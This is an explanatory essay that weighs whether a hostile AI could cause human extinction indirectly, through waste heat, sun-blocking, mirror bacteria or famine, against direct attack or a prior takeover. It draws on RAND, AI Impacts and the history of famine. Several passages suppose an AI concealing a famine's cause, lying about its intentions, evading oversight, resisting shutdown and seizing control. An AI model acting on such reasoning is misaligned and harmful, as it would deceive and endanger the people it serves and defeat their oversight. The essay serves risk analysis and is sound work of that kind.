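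If waste heat equalled a tenth of absorbed sunlight, the top 100 metres of the ocean would take several years to warm by most of the 7°C. In the version with yearly doubling, the worst heat would therefore arrive a few years later than the table shows. The land would warm sooner than the sea.

Waste heat also differs from greenhouse gases in that it stops when the machines stop, which helps survivors. If people still ran the power stations, a catastrophe that killed most of them would shut down much of the industry, and the planet would begin to cool. Balbi and Lingam similarly say that growth might lead to a collapse that reduces energy use and prevents extinction. Waste heat is therefore most dangerous when an industry can operate without people, as in AISafety.info's argument and the later part of Critch's story.

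Even a machine economy run without concern for people might not heat the Earth this much, because heat damages electronics and makes computing less efficient. Balbi and Lingam suggest that a growing civilisation could produce its energy and release its heat in space. The danger would be greatest if industry grew very quickly on Earth before it could move elsewhere, or if many firms competed and none would pay to reduce the heat.

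### Why solar power changes the sum

Fossil and nuclear fuels release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in them. A solar panel adds heat to the planet only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would have reflected into space, because the rest would have warmed the Earth anyway.

The Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. In Balbi and Lingam's ideal case, perfectly black panels absorb all the light, so only 30% of the energy they collect is new heat. If these panels supplied the same 12,200 TW with no losses, waste heat would warm the planet by about 2°C instead of 7°C.

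But supplying 12,200 TW would take panels covering about 7% of the Earth's surface, equal to a quarter of all land, even if they turned all sunlight into power and clouds never got in the way. Real panels turn roughly a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would need about 35% of the Earth's surface, more than all the land there is. They would also absorb five times as much light as perfect panels for the same power, which could cancel out their advantage over nuclear fuel if they replaced surfaces as bright as the planet's average. Panels over forests or open sea would add less heat, because those surfaces are already darker than average.

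A solar-powered industry on Earth would therefore probably take people's farmland before it made the planet too hot. Its warming would also be limited to about 27°C, which the formula gives if black panels covered the whole planet and it reflected nothing, because there would be no more sunlight to collect. An industry could exceed this limit by using mirrors or panels in space to send extra energy to Earth, but that energy would heat the planet just as nuclear power would.

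Wind, tidal and hydroelectric power add little or no direct heat, because they use energy that is already moving through air and water. Balbi and Lingam doubt that these sources could support exponential growth for long.

### Blocking the sun

Machines in space could also cool the planet by blocking sunlight. RAND's *Manipulating the Climate* mentions an old proposal to do this deliberately, using a giant reflective mesh to fight global warming. A shade meant to cool the Earth by a degree or two would block only about 2% of sunlight. An industry that collected the sun's energy in space might block much more as a side effect.

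The formula for waste heat also applies here, with the lost sunlight entered as a negative number. These results are calculated with the Earth's reflectivity and greenhouse effect held constant.

| Sunlight blocked | Change in temperature | New average |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −1.5°C | 13°C |
| 10% | −7.5°C | 7°C |
| 50% | −46°C | −31°C |
| 90% | −126°C | −111°C |

The real cooling could be much greater than the formula gives, because snow and sea ice reflect sunlight and cool the planet further. In a climate model that Aiko Voigt and Jochem Marotzke ran in 2010, losing 6% to 9% of sunlight was enough to freeze the oceans all the way to the equator. The threshold differs slightly in other models. So blocking a tenth of the sunlight might leave a frozen planet, even though the formula gives an average temperature of 7°C.

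Unlike soot from burning cities, a shade maintained by machines could last indefinitely. Even refuges such as New Zealand, which might survive a temporary winter, would eventually be unable to grow crops or catch fish.

To block a tenth of the sunlight, such a shade would have to cover at least 13 million square kilometres, more than the area of Canada. In 2006, the astronomer Roger Angel designed a cloud of small spacecraft that would block 1.8% of sunlight and weigh about 20 million tonnes. A version that blocked 10% would weigh about 110 million tonnes. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year, and at that rate launching the shade from Earth would take tens of thousands of years. Machines would have to build most of it from material already in space.

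A shade of this kind would also need constant steering. Small errors in position grow at the point between the Earth and the sun where Angel proposed putting the spacecraft, so the cloud would drift apart if its controls failed. As with waste heat, the damage would last only as long as the machines kept working, unless the planet had already frozen over. The ice would then keep reflecting sunlight after the shade had gone, and the Earth might stay frozen for a very long time.

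The most extreme possibility is a Dyson swarm, a huge number of collectors around the sun that capture most of its light. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so the builders could leave a gap for that light to reach Earth and lose almost none of the total. As in Greenblatt's argument, whether they did so would depend on whether they cared at all about the people on Earth.

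A swarm that left the Earth in total darkness could still warm it, because the swarm must eventually release the energy it collects. If its collectors were closer to the sun than the Earth is and gave off heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much energy as before, but as invisible infrared light. Many places might stay above freezing, but plants could not grow, because infrared light of this kind can't power photosynthesis.

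Even in darkness and cold, a small community might survive with a source of heat and power. Five thousand people consume food energy at a rate of about half a megawatt. Indoor crops turn perhaps 1 or 2% of the electricity used by their lamps into food energy, so feeding those people would take roughly 25 to 50 megawatts. Iceland's geothermal power stations can produce more than 700 megawatts. But the survivors might not be able to keep turbines, lamps and pumps working for generations without the factories that now make the parts. Whoever or whatever had blocked out the sun might also interfere with the geothermal wells.

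### Mirror bacteria

All these physical changes require an enormous industry, whereas bacteria multiply by themselves. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made and which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*).

Many of these molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life consistently uses one form of each. Its proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in its DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Some chemicals are identical to their mirror images, so the bacterium could live in the ordinary world if it found enough of the right nutrients.

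Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror microbe, whose molecules have the opposite handedness. Enzymes that break down ordinary bacteria could fail for the same reason. People, other animals and plants have different defences, but many of these depend on ordinary handedness, so all of them could be vulnerable to the same organism. The viruses and microscopic predators that usually keep bacteria in check might not be able to infect or digest it either.

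One of the main reasons to expect survivors is that fish, grain and livestock normally fail for different reasons, but mirror bacteria might harm crops, farm animals and people together. Communities can often escape a pandemic by keeping strangers away, but bacteria that lived in soil and water could spread without infected travellers, so an island that closed its harbour would not necessarily be safe.

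The warning is more credible because several of its signatories had wanted to make mirror life. Adamala had worked towards mirror cells and now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, according to some of its members in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. The group estimated that someone could build a mirror bacterium within 10 to 30 years. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says the ability was at least a decade away at the time of the warning and would need major technical advances and large investments. An AI trying to release mirror bacteria would therefore have to solve problems that no laboratory has solved, although progress in AI is helping to bring mirror life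 closer, according to the newspaper.

Scientists disagree about how well such a bacterium would do outside a laboratory. It would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria, according to The Straits Times. Infection might also be harder. Many bacteria cause disease by attaching to cells or releasing toxins that fit molecules in the body, and a reversed bacterium might not fit them. British government science advisers have raised this doubt, according to the Russian-language article *Опасность зеркальной жизни* on kz24.news. The article says the popular claim that mirror bacteria would certainly destroy all life goes too far, since nobody has observed such an organism.

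The scientists gave a narrower warning, that they could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The warning did not cover every species, and even a very dangerous infection might not kill every member of a species. People might survive because they resisted it, lived where it could not grow, or took drugs designed to work against mirror molecules. But survivors would need enough healthy plants or animals to eat, and those species would face the same infection year after year. Mirror bacteria could therefore plausibly meet both the reach and completeness premises, but no experiment has shown that they would, and the evidence does not support a precise probability.

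The speed of the damage is also hard to predict. An infection could kill a person within days, but the bacteria could take years or decades to spread through the world's soils and seas. People might use that time to build protected farms and find treatments. However, the bacteria would not need machines to keep them going, as a shade in space or a hot factory would, so stopping whoever released them would not solve the problem.

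A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning, and scientists arranged meetings to test its findings. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists the National University of Singapore among the hosts, and kz24.news reports that the university held an international conference on mirror life on 28 September 2026. Earlier that year, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that self-replicating mirror cells might, in some scenarios, spread through people or the environment.

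In July 2026, RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that governments must act before the first organism exists, because there would be few reliable warning signs and containment might be impossible by then. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, since secrecy could lead rivals to suspect a weapons programme. Its researchers started from the scientists' assessment of the danger, so the strategy does not independently confirm the biology.

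No worldwide ban on mirror organisms was in place by early October 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that US government documents mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing limits on dangerous biological research, but this is weak evidence that a rule is coming. The Straits Times calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Under its proposal, researchers could still make individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

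## Whether this route is faster or cheaper than direct attack

An AI system trying to kill people would have a reason to ruin their food, water or air only if this took less effort or risk than attacking them directly. The claim that the indirect route is "fast and efficient" combines separate claims about how soon large numbers of people would die, how soon the last person would die, how much warning people would get, how much physical work the system would have to do, and how badly it would damage itself.

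A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within days but would probably leave billions alive. Extreme heating might kill everyone, but it would require an enormous industry and take years or decades to have its full effect. The table compares five routes, using rough judgements based on the research on each.

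| Route | First mass deaths | Last death | Warning | Physical work | Damage to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Weeks to months | Probably never, unless the cause persists everywhere | Months | Very large, if every source of food has to fail | High while people run its power supply |
| Ecosystem decline | Decades | Centuries, if ever | Decades | Very large | Gradual, as the human economy weakens |
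| Extreme heating | Years to decades | Decades or longer, but could reach everyone | Years, unless the cause is hidden | An enormous new industry | High, because heat harms machines too |
| Nuclear war | Hours | Probably never | Very little | Weapons exist, but people guard them | Severe damage to power grids and factories |
| Pandemic | Weeks to months | Uncertain, because some groups would isolate themselves | Weeks | Hard to estimate, and reaching isolated groups adds to it | Machines survive, but the people who run them die |

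None of the five routes is clearly both fast and able to kill everyone. Those that start killing soonest tend to leave survivors, while extreme heating, which seems most likely to kill everyone, requires the most construction. An agent could combine several methods, as RAND warns, but it would then also be attacking people directly.

An agent that wanted every human dead would also have to kill the last few thousand, which could take far more effort per person than killing the first billion.

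### How quickly hunger kills

Alex de Waal (2025), in *Towards a Social Theory of Genocidal Starvation*, says that a healthy adult with no food takes 60 to 80 days to die. Children and frail people die sooner, and anyone who gets a little food lasts longer. If every harvest failed and people shared the world's cereal stocks equally, the stocks would run out after about 197 days, and healthy adults would begin to starve to death about nine months after the failure. Real famines are much less orderly, so some people would starve in the first months and others would still have food years later.

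Few people in a famine die of starvation alone. *The Purposes of Starvation* (Conley and de Waal, 2019) explains that infectious disease is usually the immediate cause of death. Hungry people crowd into camps and towns where water and sanitation have broken down, and catch diseases such as cholera and measles. *The end of famine?* (de Waal, 2017) reports that children under five account for half to two-thirds of the deaths in most historical famines. Disease could make a famine kill faster than the calorie figures imply, but it also makes the death toll depend on local conditions such as access to clean water.

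The people most able to fight back are usually the last to starve. De Waal gives the example of an army besieging 50,000 fighters in an enclave of two million people. Children usually starve first, then adult civilians, and armed men last, so the army would have to starve the other 1,950,000 people before it could expect the fighters to succumb. De Waal thinks the real aim of such a siege is to turn the civilians against the fighters. An AI that tried to defeat humanity through hunger would face the same problem on a larger scale. Soldiers, officials and anyone else with first claim on the food would be among the last to weaken, and they are the people most able to attack its data centres.

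### What people do with a warning

Damage that works through hunger or climate is slow and visible, so people can use the time to find other food and stop the cause. This is the main objection to the idea that the indirect route would be quick.

Famine researchers have good evidence that famines come with warning. Conley and de Waal write that "No modern famine has unfolded in silence". The United Nations now uses a classification system that measures how bad conditions are in a particular place, so relief agencies don't have to wait for a count of the dead. Warnings often work. De Waal says prompt government action prevented significant mortality in Ethiopia's severe food crises of 2002 and 2015. Better public health and emergency relief have also made famines much less deadly since 1945.

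But the warning is useful only if people with food and power act on it. In July 2021, an independent committee of famine experts set out four scenarios for Tigray, an Ethiopian region then at war. According to de Waal, the worst scenario came true, but the Ethiopian government prevented investigators from collecting the data that would have confirmed it. China's famine of 1958–1962 killed more than 25 million people and remained a state secret for over twenty years. China's leaders and the people who were starving knew about it at the time, so secrecy mainly hid the famine from outsiders who might have helped.

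These cases give reason to doubt that a visible disaster will bring a good response. They are weaker evidence that a failed response would end in extinction. Roughly 19 out of 20 people in China survived the deadliest famine on record, although a worldwide famine would leave no unaffected countries to send help or feed the survivors afterwards.

An AI might hide the cause of a famine even if it couldn't hide the famine. If crops failed on several continents and investigators blamed the weather or an unfamiliar disease, they might spend months on useless remedies while the AI carried on. But people can slaughter livestock, ration grain or plant potatoes without knowing why the wheat died, so concealment would protect the AI better than it would prevent people from adapting. To stop them from adapting, the AI would also have to interfere with the potatoes, fishing boats and grain stores, and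 every extra intervention would give investigators more evidence.

Extreme heating is a partial exception, because gases released before anyone found the factories would go on warming the planet for centuries.

Climate change is a more troubling test of the objection, because nobody has hidden its cause. Scientists have warned about it for decades, yet carbon dioxide levels have kept rising, partly because people benefit from burning fuel. They would not benefit from an enemy's attack on their crops, so they would probably respond to it much faster. Critch's automated companies, however, would supply cheap goods while they used up the farmland. The objection is therefore strong against deliberate ruin but much weaker against ruin that is a side effect of something people want.

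### Power before starvation

The history of deliberate famine shows what attackers have needed to starve people. The World Peace Foundation's list of famines and forced mass starvation since 1870 has 61 entries, each of which killed at least 100,000 people. According to de Waal, they killed just over 100 million people in total, and political decisions and military tactics were often among the causes. Those deaths, spread over about 140 years, equal roughly 1.2% of the present world population.

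Very few of the people who have starved a group were trying to kill everyone in it. Conley and de Waal identify nine uses of starvation. One is extermination, and the others include gaining territory, controlling or punishing a population, and stealing its property. They find few unambiguous cases of starvation on the scale of extermination.

In two of these cases, the attackers used desert conditions to kill people. German troops drove the Herero of what is now Namibia to the edge of the Kalahari in 1904 and cut them off from water. About 40,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama died in the genocide. Ottoman forces marched Armenians towards the arid lands of Syria and Iraq in 1915 and 1916, where hunger and thirst caused most of the deaths.

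Conley and de Waal argue that without such a landscape, an attacker needs a highly organised state. In Ukraine in 1932–1933, Stalin's government took food from the countryside, restricted trade and stopped people from leaving to look for more. About 3.3 million people died. The government could do this because its police, officials and party members already controlled the villages.

Nazi Germany's Hunger Plan is the nearest historical precedent for mass killing through the food supply. Its planners expected to starve about 30 million people in the Soviet Union and send the food to German soldiers and civilians. In *The Nazi killing mentality*, an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Adam Tooze says the plan was never fully operational because Germany had too few forces behind the front. Millions of Soviet prisoners of war died because they were confined to camps and could not look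 for food. Tooze says that starving whole cities proved utterly unrealistic, because people who were not confined left for the countryside, traded on the black market or grew food.

The siege of Leningrad shows that an army can starve a large part of a city by surrounding it. About a million people died there, but the city held out. In eastern Ghouta, a few kilometres from Damascus, Syrian government forces besieged about 400,000 people for five years. Even this small area near the capital was hard to seal completely. Conley and de Waal say that residents brought in supplies by digging tunnels and paying enormous bribes.

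In all these cases, the attackers could starve people because they already controlled the land, the roads or the camp gates. An AI would first need something like an occupying army on every continent to starve people this way, and it could use that army to kill them more directly.

The comparison has limits, because these attackers mostly took food away from people or stopped it from reaching them. Nobody has been able to destroy food production everywhere, and an agent that could would not need to guard roads. Human attackers also needed food. The German planners wanted Ukraine's harvest, so they had no reason to destroy its fields permanently, while a machine that doesn't eat would have no use for the harvest. The history is therefore good evidence about how hard it is to withhold food, but only indirect evidence about the effects of destroying it.

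Tooze also argues that the Hunger Plan looked workable on paper because the officials who wrote it were balancing figures, far from the people they meant to starve. People arguing about AI can make the same mistake if they reason from the world's total calories to everyone's death, because the total leaves out everything people do to get food once the official supply has stopped.

### An agent that still needs people

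Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that the AI would probably lose too, because its computers need electricity, and people run the power stations and replace broken parts. The specialised chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, with a few firms at each step and much of the knowledge in their engineers' heads.

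Famine would be an especially awkward method for an AI that still needed human workers. Hungry engineers would leave their jobs to look for food long before most of them died, so the electricity could fail while billions of people were still alive and trying to find out who was responsible. The AI might keep its own workers fed. Governments have used food to control people, and de Waal describes how the British in Malaya moved people into guarded villages and strictly controlled their rations. But the AI would then have to keep its workers alive, probably with their families, for as long as it needed them. Chip-making alone would require workers in several countries.

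AI Impacts accepts that the AI might learn to do the work itself, but says the AI could be confident of this only after testing every skill. Suppose that keeping itself running involves 300 essential tasks and that it has a 99% chance of managing each one. If the chances are independent, it has only about a 5% chance of managing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At 99.99% per task, that chance rises to 97%. The AI could make this improvement only through practice, and people would notice it practising chip manufacture or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

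The calculation is too harsh in one respect, because a system that failed at a task could try again. Its existing chips would not all break on the same day, so it might have years to learn. A commenter on the AI Impacts page complains that the argument overlooks partial solutions of this kind. The commenter thinks an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long.

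AI Impacts also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore a reason to survive. An AI without them might not care if it destroyed itself, but it would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. An AI in a hurry is a harder case, because if it expected people to shut it down next month, it might accept a large risk of failing in five years.

Automation would remove the objection once machines could generate power, obtain raw materials, and make and repair everything they depended on, including the chips and the repair machines, without human help. If only people could make even one essential part, the agent would still depend on them. The machines would also have to withstand the damage the agent was causing, which would be a demanding requirement if it planned to heat the planet. This would take robots as well as software. RAND researchers who studied the combination of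 advanced AI with mobile, dexterous robots warn that it could create significant systemic vulnerabilities, and they see no straightforward way to regulate it. AI Impacts adds that a robot with hands as good as a person's would still have to learn each job, as people do.

An agent that no longer needed people would not harm itself by killing them, whether by famine, a pandemic or a robot army. Automation therefore does not make famine the easier choice. It may even favor direct attack, because machines that can run mines and power stations by themselves could probably also overpower people.

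### Taking control first

RAND's team asked how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that an AI might not need to do so to win, because people who seize power usually only need to show enough strength to stop their opponents from resisting. In 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered.

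The Observatory thinks an AI could also use persuasion to weaken resistance, or steal money and hire people to do what it could not do itself. Once people had lost control, the AI could cause human extinction by any method and over any period. The threshold for this kind of disaster is therefore much lower than the one RAND tested.

Rotterdam is a weak basis for a worldwide estimate. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands. Its presence made the threat of further bombing credible, and it occupied the country after the surrender. The Dutch also expected to survive surrendering, as most of them did. People who believed that an AI meant to kill them all would have much less to gain by surrendering, although the AI could lie about its intentions. Finally, the war continued after the Netherlands fell, whereas an AI would need to prevent resistance everywhere.

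The later history of the occupation fits the pattern of other deliberate famines. In the autumn of 1944, after more than four years of occupation, the German authorities blocked food shipments to the western Netherlands, and roughly 20,000 people died in the famine that winter.

Even with these weaknesses, the Observatory's argument changes what a sceptic has to show, because killing everyone is far more plausible for an agent that rules the world. Remote islands, stored grain and separate rivers protect people against a single attack, but much less against an agent that can return to the same island every year for a century. It would not have to find every survivor quickly, and nobody would be able to organise a response to a slow decline.

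If extinction may take centuries after a takeover, ruining the biosphere can't also be called a fast way to cause it. One expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* accepts this, saying that humanity could die out "quite quickly" after a rogue AI event or more gradually as people lost their power. The claim that this route is easier than direct attack also becomes weaker, because an agent in full control would have no particular reason to choose famine over other methods. It might never choose a method at all, if its industry was going to make the planet uninhabitable anyway. Deliberate destruction would then be very similar to destruction as a side effect, and the dangerous step in both is the takeover.

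RAND and the Observatory are closer on this point than their exchange suggests. RAND's conditions for extinction include that the AI controls physical systems and can run without people, and an AI that met both would already have most of what the Observatory means by control. The Sociable, summarising RAND's report, likewise says that even considerable devastation would depend on giving AI access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. RAND and the Observatory disagree mainly about whether the killing or the takeover is the hard part.

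*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that begins after such a takeover has partly happened. Participants in four sessions played senior US officials advising on how to respond to a "robot insurgency". In the scenario, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run critical infrastructure such as water and power supplies. The exercise can help governments prepare, but it assumes this control from the start, so it provides no evidence that an AI could obtain it.

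The AI incidents of 2026 are weak evidence of that too. Axios mentions recent cases in which AI agents acted autonomously and maliciously, but it describes none in which an AI took command of farms or heavy industry. It also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't cause a loss of control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Access to real-world systems matters especially for the indirect route, since an AI can't ruin harvests or heat the planet without machines or people.
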